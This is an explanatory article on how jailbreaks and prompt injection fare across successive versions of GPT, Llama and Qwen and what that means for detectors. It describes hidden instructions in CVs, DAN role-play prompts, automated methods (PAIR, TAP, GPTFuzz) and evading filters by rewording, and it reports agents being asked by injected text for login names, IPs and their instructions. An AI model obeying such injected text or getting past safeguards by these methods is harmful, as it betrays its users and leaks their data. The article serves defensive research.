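# How prompt injection and jailbreaking change with each new AI model, and what that means for detecting them

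## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the tools that look for them

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, by computing which tokens are likely to come next and adding one. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which companies build many applications, including chatbots, coding assistants, email summarisers, and agents, which let the model take actions such as opening web pages or sending messages. People can use ordinary language both to steer these applications and to attack them.

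Developers often replace the model under an application, sometimes without announcing it. An attack text that worked on the old model may fail on the new one, as happened with well-known prompts against ChatGPT, and a different text may start to work. Anyone who runs a detector, a separate program or model that judges whether an input or output is part of an attack, therefore has to consider how long it will stay effective.

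### One stream of text

A recruiter might use a program built on a language model to sort job applications. The developer has written standing instructions to score each CV against the job's requirements. The recruiter types a message, and the program fetches a CV. The program then joins the instructions, message and CV into one long sequence, with special markers where each speaker's part begins, and gives it to the model to continue.

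The markers are only more tokens. In training, the model has learned to give more weight to text behind the developer's marker than to text in a file, but this is only a tendency, and nothing in the machinery enforces it. The programmer Simon Willison reports that models even infer who is speaking partly from writing style. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that a language model draws no distinction between data and instructions, because it only ever handles the next token.

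In his example, a job candidate hides an instruction in a CV to approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter never sees it, but the model receives it in the same input as the recruiter's request and may act on it. This is prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of the developer or user. The recruiter is the victim, and the injection is indirect because the candidate has no access to the recruiter's software and instead plants the text in material the model will read.

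In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse to write insults about real people. A user could get around this by asking for a comic play in which one character has a colleague's name, so that the model writes the insult as dialogue.

People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, including people who write the standards. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, once gave "jailbreaking" in its *LLM01* as another name for direct prompt injection, where the attacker types into the application. Willison, who popularised the term prompt injection in 2022, defines it more strictly. According to maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, he counts an attack as prompt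 injection only if someone has joined trusted text to untrusted text. Blue41 describes jailbreaking as an attacker's goal and prompt injection as a method that can serve that goal or others, such as stealing data.

Jailbreaks target a model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests and follow the right instructions. The security firm Pillar Security notes that this training differs between models, so they respond differently to the same jailbreak. Prompt injection exploits the way the application combines texts, which a new model doesn't change. A particular jailbreak will therefore probably stop working after an upgrade, while prompt injection as a class will probably still work. Particular injection texts can still fail on a new model, since developers also train models to prioritize a user's instructions over anything in a file.

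### What changes when the model changes

Developers can add known attacks to a model's safety training before release, which stops those texts from working. The training also changes what else the model refuses, in ways that nobody has fully mapped.

Abilities change as well, and it is not obvious whether greater ability makes models easier or harder to inject. Willison, in *51 items tagged “promptinjection”*, described in March 2024 a test that inserted a stray question into a passage of text and counted a failure if the model answered it. All the models did badly, and stronger ones such as GPT-4 could do worse, presumably because they were better at noticing and following the buried instruction. More recent evidence leans the other way. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, took 100 injections from real web pages and had 13 models summarise the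 pages, each in four formats, for 5,200 runs in all. Small models followed the injected instruction in 4.2% of runs and models with unpublished weights in 0.6%. But large open models, at 1.2%, did worse than medium ones, at 0.6%, so size alone does not explain the differences.

An upgrade can also change the markers that show who is speaking. The old markers then have no special meaning, so forging them no longer works and detection rules that look for them become obsolete.

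Context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, also affects how resistant a model appears to be. When Khodayari and colleagues gave the models the complete server response for a page, injections succeeded in only 0.2% of runs, but 25.8% of runs ended in an error because the page was too long for some of the models. A successor with a longer context would read the whole page, including the injection.

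If a new version also comes with tools for sending email or deleting files, an injected sentence that could once only spoil a summary can make the agent use them. David C advises assuming the worst case, as if the attacker had direct access to those tools.

### Kinds of detector

The detector that needs the least computing power is a list of phrases or patterns that software compares with every input. Khodayari and colleagues used one to find their injections because more sophisticated methods would have needed too much of it across 1.2 billion web addresses. They collected phrases from earlier research and swapped in synonyms to produce a list of 3,963, which matched 31,206 times. After checking the matches, partly by hand, they kept 15,387 as real injections. The others were in places like tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. A phrase list works only if the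 person compiling it anticipates the attacker's wording or something very close to it.

Similarity search loosens that requirement. Software converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related meanings get similar numbers. It then measures how close a new input is to stored examples of known attacks, so it can flag a paraphrase. The operator needs an earlier example of the same general idea and has to choose how close an input must be to get flagged.

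Engineers can instead train a classifier, a small model that learns which features separate attacks from harmless text by processing thousands of labelled examples. If they train it only once, it is a fixed rule like the phrase list, though a subtler one. It also depends on future inputs resembling its training examples. When they no longer do, which statisticians call distribution shift, its accuracy can fall even though the classifier hasn't changed.

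The natural answer is to retrain the classifier regularly, which requires a steady supply of new, correctly labeled attacks. Someone has to find those attacks before the classifier can be trained on them, so it always lags behind the attackers, and its value depends on how far.

A language model can judge inputs without example attacks. The operator describes what counts as an attack and what the application is for, then asks the model whether an input fits the description. Google used a model this way in a search of the public web that it published in April 2026. It first used pattern matching, which found mostly harmless text, much of it teaching material about prompt injection. Google's model Gemini then assessed whether each suspicious passage fit the document it appeared in, and people reviewed the results.

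Judges cost more and take longer than a phrase list. They also take in the suspicious text as part of their input, so they are vulnerable to the same attacks. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* describes filtering by a separate model as the most common defence against prompt injection, but insufficient so far. Even a model that recognises an attack may not resist it. In six of the runs by Khodayari and colleagues, a model pointed out the injected instruction and still followed it.

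Finally, a detector can read the model's internal activity, the numbers the model computes while processing a text, rather than the text's wording. Engineers train a small classifier, often called a probe, on those numbers. Like any other classifier, the probe needs labelled examples. Its builders also need access to the numbers, which customers of a closed model usually lack. Each probe is tied to one model. After an upgrade, the same sentence produces different numbers, so the engineers have to retrain the probe.

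### Why signatures fit badly

Traditional antivirus software relies heavily on signatures, which are fingerprints of known malicious files. Virus writers have long evaded signatures by scrambling their code, but this takes some technical work because the program must still contain instructions that a processor will execute. By contrast, anyone can reword a request in English in a minute and keep its meaning.

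Security engineers tend to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, the attack it is named after. SQL is the language applications use to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into, say, the name field of a web form. If the application inserts the fragment into its own query without safeguards, the database executes it. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* notes that both attacks disguise commands as user input.

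David C thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it implies that prompt injection can be fixed in the same way. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the structure of the query separately from the values that fill it. The database engine then never interprets a value as a command, whatever the attacker types, so nobody needs a list of bad inputs. Language models have nothing equivalent, since they receive instructions and data as the same kind of input. He concludes that there is a good chance prompt injection will never have a proper fix of that sort. He singles out blocking known bad phrases as a technique to be wary of, because there are "infinite ways to rephrase an attack".

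Others have come to agree. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs OWASP's project on generative AI, told ReversingLabs that when the project began, prompt injection seemed comparable to SQL injection, which developers could largely avoid with enough care. He said that this assumption proved false. Gavish (2026) likewise says in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that prompt injection is not a problem that can be solved once and then left alone.

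Detection can still be useful. David C himself recommends logging what a system does, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts leave traces. Some evidence also supports phrase lists. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates account for 95% of the injections they confirmed, and they suggest that defenders could achieve a lot by targeting those. But they found these injections by searching for known phrases, so the results were likely to be repetitive, and the data would leave out any attacker who avoided those phrases.

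### Measuring errors

A detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of attacks it misses. Making a detector stricter usually lowers the false negative rate but raises the false positive rate, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

Even a tiny false positive rate can produce more false alarms than people can review, because harmless inputs vastly outnumber attacks. In the largest archive that Khodayari and colleagues searched, the phrases flagged 20,350 pages, of which 9,676 contained a real injection. More than half of the flagged pages were false alarms, even though the false positive rate was only about nine in a million. A rate of 1% would have produced about 12 million false alarms.

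The false negative rate of that search is unknown because nobody knows how many injections the phrases missed. The researchers therefore call their count a lower bound. Most published false negative rates come from static tests, which use a fixed list of known attacks, so they hold only for attacks like those on the list.

Attack success rate measures how often an attacker succeeds, and it depends heavily on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. If an attacker tries ten texts in each of 20 test scenarios and exactly one works in each, the success rate is 10% of attempts but 100% of scenarios. The rate by scenario is closer to what a patient attacker cares about.

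Where a detector stands in front of a model, an attack has to get past both:

attack success rate = (share of attacks the detector misses) × (share of those missed attacks that the model obeys)

If the detector misses 20% of attacks and the model follows 5% of those, 1% of attacks succeed. If an upgraded model follows half of the missed attacks, the success rate rises to 10%, even though the detector still misses 20%. A better-trained model can also make a mediocre detector look good.

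### How serious the threat is

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its ten greatest risks for applications built on language models in August 2026, and prompt injection came first for the third time running. OWASP checked its vote among practitioners against 7,714 real incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports, however, that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone.

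OWASP says few clean successes reach a public database because teams work hard to stop prompt injection. That may well be right, but the count would be just as low if attackers rarely tried it, and the incident data are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

Surveys of the web suggest that serious attackers were scarce until at least early 2026. Khodayari and colleagues, whose main snapshot dates from October 2025, found injections on 285 of 24.8 million hosts. Many came from site owners who wanted to keep AI crawlers away or spoil their output. Google found pranks, attempts to get a business recommended, and a few crude attempts to steal data or wipe a computer. Its malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google didn't estimate how common such pages are. By August, Underhill (2026) was reporting in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect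 Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to target agents.

A successful injection can clearly do more damage than before. Excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its task requires, rose from sixth place to third. Invicti reports that, for this risk, the vote matches the incidents. OWASP advises developers to assume that someone will eventually fool the model and to limit what it can reach when that happens.

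Hostile text can also come from an established company. In December 2026 a developer found that Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese cloud provider, was answering some ordinary queries from his AI agent with a block of English text. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the text was worded as a technical requirement and asked the agent for the computer's login name, its public IP address, the address of the project's code repository and the agent's operating instructions. It arrived over a connection with a valid certificate for the company's domain. Alibaba Cloud called it a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop sending such prompts. The company has not said whether any agent sent the data.

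## Known jailbreak prompts on successive versions of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users soon began sharing prompts that got it to ignore its safety training. The most famous one had it play a character called DAN, short for "do anything now", who had no rules to follow. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced DAN to a Reddit post of 8 January 2023 and collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared by the end of that year, mostly on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites.

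Amateurs wrote most of the jailbreak prompts. Of the 803 accounts that posted one, 79% did so only once, though 28 kept improving theirs for more than 100 days. Prompts were longest in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released versions with stronger security. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts in public because they feared detection. DAN and its close variants stopped spreading after October.

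### Three snapshots of GPT-3.5

OpenAI let developers use dated snapshots of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, so researchers could run the same prompt on the versions from 1 March, 13 June and 6 November 2023.

Shen and colleagues sorted their collection by similarity of wording into 131 groups, which they call communities. They took five prompts from each of the 11 largest: the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two at random. They combined each of these 55 prompts with 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy ruled out. The questions covered 13 areas, such as fraud, malware and legal advice, with 30 questions in each. They tried every combination five times, for a total of 107,250 attempts per model. They also tested 129 prompts from the smaller communities. An attempt succeeded only if the reply answered the question, so a general description of the topic didn't count.

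The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded in Shen and colleagues' tests. "Best" is the success rate for the most effective single prompt.

| GPT-3.5 version | Question alone | Major communities, average | Major communities, best | Smaller communities, average | Smaller communities, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
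| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The first column is high because GPT-3.5 readily answered some questions that the policy forbade. In March it answered 97% of those about political lobbying and 5% of those about illegal activity.

Little changed between March and June. In November the well-known prompts became much less effective, and 39 of the 55 worked less than 10% of the time. But three prompts from the smaller communities, two from Discord and one from the website FlowGPT, still succeeded in more than 80% of attempts. Testing the November version only with well-known jailbreaks would have made it look much safer than it was.

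In the November tests, old jailbreak prompts made GPT-3.5 less likely to answer forbidden questions. It answered them 41.6% of the time when they were asked alone, but only 10.3% of the time inside a well-known jailbreak. When Shen and colleagues put harmless questions, such as what one plus one makes, inside the failed prompts, GPT-3.5 refused those too.

They then reworded the old prompts with machine translation, language-model paraphrases, and typos. Average success rose from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the technique. That is no better than asking the question alone, so rewording seems to have stopped most prompts from lowering the success rate without restoring much of their earlier effectiveness. The strongest prompts recovered more, with the best rate rising from 47.7% to as much as 85.7% when typos affected a tenth of the words. Finding a rewording that beat the original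 took seven to ten attempts on average, and fewer than four for the strongest prompts.

### Prompts made afresh for each version

In *All in How You Ask for It*, Takemoto (2024) put the same 390 questions to the same three snapshots and compared two kinds of attack. The first used handwritten prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection, 24 for each question. The second used a short program that had the target model itself reword the forbidden question in milder language until a version got an answer or the program had made 25 tries. For both attacks, Takemoto counted a question as a success if any try worked.

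The handwritten prompts succeeded on 77.2% of questions in the March version, 66.1% in June and 51.3% in November. The freshly made prompts succeeded on more than 80% in all three versions. In the November version they succeeded on 81.0%, and the successful attacks took about four tries on average.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with those in the table. An attacker with 24 tries needs only one prompt that still works, which is probably why Takemoto saw a gradual decline while Shen and colleagues saw a collapse. Even 51.3% overstates how well the old prompts worked. In November they got answers to every question about political lobbying and legal opinions, but GPT-3.5 would have answered most of those without a jailbreak. They got answers to only 6.7% of the questions about fraud and 10% of those about illegal activity, compared with 66.7% and 60% for the fresh prompts.

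Takemoto also found that, with GPT-3.5 as the target, the success rate fell from 81.0% to 65.1% when Google's Gemini-Pro reworded the questions instead of GPT-3.5 itself. The prompts worked best on the model that had produced them, so a stored collection would probably work less well on a different model. The program avoids this problem by generating new prompts.

### The switch of 16 February 2024

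Both of these studies compared stored snapshots, but Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) observed an upgrade as it happened. For *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, later published as *JailbreakRadar*, they ran a range of attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. They used the models' general names, without a date, as many developers do, and so got whichever version OpenAI was serving at the time. On 16 February, the name "GPT-3.5" switched from the June 2023 version to one from January 2024.

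Almost every attack on GPT-3.5 became less effective at that point. The new version largely stopped the three handwritten prompts in the test, the most popular on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for jailbreaks that worked. It also stopped most attacks that disguise a question, for example by encoding it.

Three automated methods remained fairly effective. In PAIR, one language model writes a prompt, another scores the target's reply, and the first revises the prompt based on the score. TAP works similarly but tries several lines of revision at once and drops the unpromising ones. GPTFuzz makes random changes to handwritten jailbreaks and keeps the ones that work. PAIR was the only attack tested that showed no decline.

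Results on GPT-4 were much steadier, with small declines for one handwritten prompt and one kind of encoding. OpenAI didn't switch GPT-4 to a new version during the test, so the steadier results don't mean that it was harder to patch. GPT-4 is a useful comparison because the same team ran the same tests on both models over the same weeks and saw a sharp break only in the one OpenAI had replaced.

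### Attack texts and attack methods

An attack text is a specific string of words, such as one of the DAN prompts. An attack method is a procedure for producing such texts, often using the target model's replies. A model upgrade can disable every text a method has produced so far without disabling the method, because the attacker can run it again on the new model.

Reports that newer models resist jailbreaks better often leave unclear whether the attacks were created against those models or reused from others. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried 11 well-known methods on eight GPT models, among others, and found that the methods succeeded less often on newer ones. But to save money and keep the comparison fair, they produced the attack texts with only two models, Llama 2 and GPT-4o-mini. They therefore mostly measured how well ready-made texts carry over to other models.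 An attacker using PAIR would normally run it against the target itself.

Methods can also become less effective. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes two automated searches for universal jailbreaks, texts that work with many different harmful requests. The searches found many on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A failed search shows only that finding a jailbreak would cost more than the searchers spent, but in 2023 people could quickly find one online for free.

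The decline isn't always steady, either. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that a family of ready-made disguises almost never worked on Claude Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, while methods that adapt to the model's replies did best. On Fable 5.1, TAP still succeeded in roughly 8% of attempts, more than two years after Chu and colleagues found that it still worked after the GPT-3.5 switch. A much simpler attack, a single persuasive message, worked in 0.42% of attempts on Fable 5 but 7.63% on the newer Fable 5.1.

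Suppose an operator had built a detection rule from phrases in the 55 major prompts in the summer of 2023, when they worked about two thirds of the time. By November, GPT-3.5 already refused those prompts nine times in ten, and the rule could easily have missed the three obscure prompts that still worked. It would still have matched the old prompts whenever someone pasted them in, so its log would not have shown that it had lost most of its effect on the attack success rate.

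The list would still be useful for an application that stayed on the June version. How long a rule remains useful depends on which model the application uses, and an operator who requests "GPT-3.5" without a date may not notice when that model changes.

Loosening the rule to catch rewordings also tends to increase false positives. Shen and colleagues compared jailbreaks with ordinary prompts using embeddings, and found that most jailbreaks were close in meaning to harmless requests for role-playing games and stories. A similarity search broad enough to catch new versions of DAN will therefore tend to flag harmless requests too, such as asking ChatGPT to play a wizard.

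A trained classifier has a related weakness in that it catches some attacks far better than others. Chu and colleagues placed one called Prompt-Guard in front of their target models. It cut the average success rate of two of the three handwritten prompts from 41% to zero or close to it, and that of GPTFuzz from 55% to 1%, but PAIR fell only from 61% to 53% and TAP from 64% to 59%. GPTFuzz had remained fairly effective after the February upgrade. However, it starts from handwritten jailbreaks, and the prompts it generates apparently still look enough like them for a classifier to recognise. PAIR and TAP do not need such starting text. A method that still works on a new model may therefore be easy to detect if all the prompts it produces resemble each other. Researchers have since trained detectors on the same community prompts and followed them over time, as in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025).

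### Why the old prompts stopped working

OpenAI didn't disclose what it had changed, so outsiders have to infer it from the model's behaviour. The November results suggest a change aimed at the jailbreak prompts themselves. Plain questions succeeded about as often as before, so GPT-3.5 hadn't become stricter about forbidden subjects in general. Its refusal to add one and one also suggests that the prompts were the target, since the sum itself is harmless. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks.

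It could equally have been a filter in front of the model or further safety training on known jailbreaks. These are hard to tell apart from the outside, because either could refuse the sum and also miss a prompt after a few changes of wording.

The change must have come with the November version, either in the model itself or in a filter attached to that version. Takemoto used the November version as the judge in these tests, so the trials on the March and June snapshots must have taken place after its release. The handwritten prompts still worked on those snapshots, but a filter in front of OpenAI's whole service would have blocked them.

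The timing and the comparison with GPT-4 are good evidence that the new version caused the February 2024 drop, but they don't show which part of it did. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) announced an updated GPT-3.5 on 25 January. PYMNTS's summary of the announcement, *OpenAI Unveils New Models and Lower Price*, lists greater accuracy in following requested formats and a fix for a bug in non-English function calls, but doesn't mention jailbreaks. Chu and colleagues think OpenAI improved the safety training without saying so, which is plausible.

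An update made for other reasons could also have stopped long role-play prompts from working, since they depend on the model following elaborate instructions in a particular way. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed a great deal between March and June 2023 on tasks including mathematics and coding. It is harder to see how such a side effect would produce the refusals of November.

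Scoring errors probably affect the size of these numbers more than their direction. Shen and colleagues and Takemoto put the same plain questions to the same November snapshot. Shen and colleagues got answers in 41.6% of single attempts, while Takemoto got answers to only 34.4% of the questions in 25 tries each. Extra tries can't reduce success, so the two studies must have judged the replies or set up the model differently.

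Huang and colleagues compared several scoring methods with human labels on 330 difficult replies, none of them an outright refusal. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Shen and colleagues' method missed every successful jailbreak. Chu and colleagues' method caught nearly all of them, but more than three quarters of the successes it reported were false. In their own earlier test, Chu and colleagues had used GPT-4 as the judge and found 95% agreement with people on a more ordinary sample.

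Huang and colleagues also noticed that methods that rewrite a question can change its meaning, so the model answers a milder one. Takemoto's program has that risk, so its 80% figure may well be too high. But each team scored every version the same way, and a constant bias wouldn't make old prompts fail in November while new ones kept working.

The remaining explanation is chance, since training involves random choices. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these choices matter by training 150 small models. Some pairs differed only in the order of the examples in their final stage of training, which included the safety training. The best of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in only 67% of these pairs. The figure fell to 27% when the earlier, much longer stage of training had also been run again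 from scratch on the same data. So a developer who retrains a model can unintentionally change which jailbreak works best.

But luck of this kind mostly changes which prompts rank highest. When Chang and colleagues tested one model's most successful 10% of prompts on a model from a separate run on the same data, success was only about 7% lower. Shen and colleagues' major prompts lost 85% of their success between June and November. The comparison is rough, because Chang and colleagues' models have a billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3.5 is thought to have. Still, the difference between the two drops is large enough to make chance a poor explanation for the larger one.

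Chance is a better explanation for smaller changes. Chu and colleagues saw minor ups and downs on GPT-3.5 after the February switch, while the version stayed the same, and wondered whether OpenAI was still adjusting it. But they scored only one reply to each prompt. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports ten replies to each jailbreak prompt, and for nearly one prompt in five, those replies received both the lowest and the highest possible scores.

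## GPT, Llama and Qwen compared across versions

The drop in late 2023 was in one model, GPT-3.5, and may not be typical of upgrades. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) tests whether upgrades make models safer in general. The journal version (Liu and colleagues, March 2026) adds newer models and covers ten versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 13 models from Meta's Llama family and ten from Alibaba's Qwen family, up to Qwen 3.

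They attacked each model with GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP, the three automated methods that had remained fairly effective after the GPT-3.5 switch of February 2024. GPT-4 judged whether each reply answered the forbidden question. The rejection rate is the share of attempts that GPT-4 judged unsuccessful, so higher is better for the defender. Each figure is an average of three runs, with a standard deviation of at most 4.3 percentage points.

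| Version | Plain question | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 71.3% | 14.4% | 25.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 100% | 56.2% | 36.3% | 38.7% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 97.5% | 25.0% | 23.1% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 53.7% | 20.6% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 91.2% | 33.8% | 55.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 85.0% | 53.7% | 68.1% | 78.7% |
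| GPT-4, April 2024 | 69.4% | 13.7% | 63.4% | 71.9% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 53.7% | 21.9% | 10.6% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 68.1% | 45.6% | 21.9% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 71.9% | 55.0% | 22.5% | 35.0% |

GPT-3.5 became more resistant in November 2023 and then lost nearly all of the gain. Developers who requested the model without specifying a date never got the November version, because OpenAI switched the undated name directly from the June version to the January one. GPT-4 improved twice and then became less resistant, with its rejection rate for GPTFuzz falling from 53.7% to 13.7%.

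GPT-4o is the only one of the three that improved against every jailbreak method with every version. Liu and colleagues think this was to be expected, since jailbreaks had become a prominent topic by 2024. But the first GPT-4o rejected only 10.6% of PAIR attempts, while the GPT-4 version from a month earlier rejected 63.4%. Even the last GPT-4o did worse against PAIR and TAP than any version of GPT-4.

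The table's meaning depends on whether Liu and colleagues tuned the attacks separately for each version. They probably did, because the paper describes the PAIR and TAP jailbreaks working in their usual way, from the target's own replies. However, its introduction outlines a general procedure in which other models write the attack texts first and every version then receives them. The classification tests below certainly worked this way, since they used ready-made texts. If the jailbreak tests did too, the table would mostly show how well texts written beforehand work on each version.

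### Better at refusing, worse at classifying

The November version of GPT-3.5 was the most resistant to jailbreaks but did worst on a different kind of test. Liu and colleagues gave the models simple classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review was positive or negative. They made small changes to the instruction or the review, for instance by adding random characters or swapping a word for an odd synonym.

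On unaltered reviews, the November version's accuracy was 0.189, compared with 0.874 for June and 0.742 for January. With an altered instruction, it fell to 0.038, compared with 0.556 for June and 0.430 for January. Random guessing would get about half of the reviews right, so misunderstanding the reviews can't be the main explanation for the November version's low accuracy. Liu and colleagues inspected the outputs and found that this version often failed to answer in the required format.

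The researchers suspect that safety systems OpenAI introduced at the time reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy. Because OpenAI's training is secret, they tested the idea on Qwen 2 7B, which they could train themselves, using about 20,000 examples of safe behaviour. The model's rejection rate rose from 16.9% to 86.3% for the jailbreak attack PAIR and from 15.6% to 90.6% for another, TAP, while its accuracy on unaltered film reviews fell from 0.838 to 0.522. Accuracy also fell on two of the other four classification tasks and rose on the remaining two, where it had been close to zero. Safety training can therefore reduce accuracy, but the experiment can't establish that it did so in GPT-3.5.

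The same could happen to a language model used as a detector. A detector built on GPT-3.5 could have become harder to jailbreak in November 2023 but also much worse at returning a usable label.

### Plain refusals are a poor guide

The Llama and Qwen results show that testing a model only with undisguised harmful questions can be misleading. The table lists some of the rejection rates. Model size is usually measured in billions ("B") of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A base model has only learned to continue text, while chat and instruct models have been trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. All the Qwen models listed have had this further training.

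| Model | Plain question | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 99.4% | 82.5% | 88.8% | 91.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 100% | 76.2% | 43.1% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 95.6% | 61.3% | 35.0% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 96.9% | 68.1% | 58.8% | 68.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | 100% | 65.0% | 42.5% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 96.9% | 40.6% | 18.1% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3 70B, instruct | 91.2% | 67.5% | 50.0% | 46.9% |
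| Qwen 1.5 7B | 25.0% | 11.9% | 16.2% | 17.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40.0% | 21.3% | 16.9% | 16.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 90.6% | 13.7% | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 21.9% | 8.8% | 34.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 91.9% | 23.8% | 14.9% | 20.6% |

Between Qwen 1.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, rejection of plain forbidden questions rose from 25.0% to 90.6%, but rejection of the three attacks rose by less than two percentage points. The 72B models improved even more on plain questions but became clearly worse against PAIR and TAP.

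Liu and colleagues also report a performance drop rate:

performance drop rate = (rejection of plain questions − rejection under attack) ÷ rejection of plain questions

Qwen 3 8B rejects slightly more PAIR attempts than Qwen 1.5 7B. For PAIR, this ratio worsens from 0.35 to 0.80 only because the newer model refuses so many more plain questions, so the raw rates are more useful to an operator.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the Llama 3 family performed much worse overall. For jailbreaks, this applies mainly to the base models, which few operators would offer to the public. From Llama 2 chat to Llama 3 instruct, rejection rose in four of the six comparisons in the table and fell in the other two.

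The rejection rate is also a weak measure of refusal in base models. Llama 2 7B rejected 91.2% of TAP attempts before any safety training, while its chat version rejected only 55.6%. The base model probably rambled without answering the question rather than refusing, but the measure counts both as rejections.

### Why other studies disagree

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that collected the DAN prompts, built a testing framework, PandaGuard, and used it to run 19 attack methods on 49 models. They found that safety did not improve steadily with release date. Newer models varied more in safety than older ones, and Qwen 3 could be less safe than Qwen 2.5. The Qwen finding fits Liu and colleagues' results for the 32B models, where Qwen 3 rejected slightly fewer PAIR and TAP attempts than Qwen 2.5.

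Huang and colleagues report more encouraging results in JailMeter. They tested 12 GPT and Llama models with 660 attacks, made by applying each of 11 jailbreaking methods to 60 harmful questions. The attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly among models of the same family.

Differences between the judges probably explain much of the disagreement. For GPT-4o, Shen, Zhao and colleagues report an attack success rate below 3%, whereas Liu and colleagues' rejection rates imply success in 45% to 89% of attempts, depending on the version and method. Part of that gap arises because the first figure averages 19 methods, including weak ones, and the second comes from three strong ones. But the two teams also define success differently. Shen, Zhao and colleagues count only replies to which the judge gives the top score of 10. Liu and colleagues used Chu and colleagues' scoring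 instructions, which count a reply as a success if it gives any relevant information or even shows a willingness to provide it. Those instructions produced mostly false successes in Huang and colleagues' test of difficult replies.

A judge's strictness can affect both the measured attack success rate and its trend across versions. If an old model gives full answers and its successor gives vague ones, a strict judge will record a big improvement, while a lenient judge will record none. JailMeter is fairly strict. It removes everything irrelevant to the harmful question from a reply, then checks whether the rest is a complete answer.

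Different models can give different results when judging jailbreaks, even with the same instructions. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 apply a strict scoring method called StrongREJECT, it did not identify any successful jailbreaks. Shen, Zhao and colleagues compared judges using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was only 0.07 to 0.13 between a simple search for refusal phrases and the language-model judges.

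The studies also used different attacks. JailMeter's downward trend may partly reflect its use of ready-made attack texts from two older models. Shen, Zhao and colleagues had one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, write the attacks for every target. This makes the comparison fair, but a real attacker could use a much more capable model.

Finally, the three studies tested different models. JailMeter's come from two developers, while PandaGuard's come from many, some of whom invest far more in safety than others. Proprietary models such as GPT and Claude generally did better in PandaGuard than open ones. If less careful developers released more of the recent models, each developer's models could improve over time without the collection improving as a whole.

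### Larger models

The evidence on model size is just as mixed. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the 70B version of Llama 3 instruct rejected fewer attempts than the 8B version on all three methods. Shen, Zhao and colleagues found that larger models of the same generation tended to be safer. Huang and colleagues point out that small models sometimes seem safe because they can't follow a complicated attack well enough to produce a useful answer. This apparent safety will disappear as small models become more capable.

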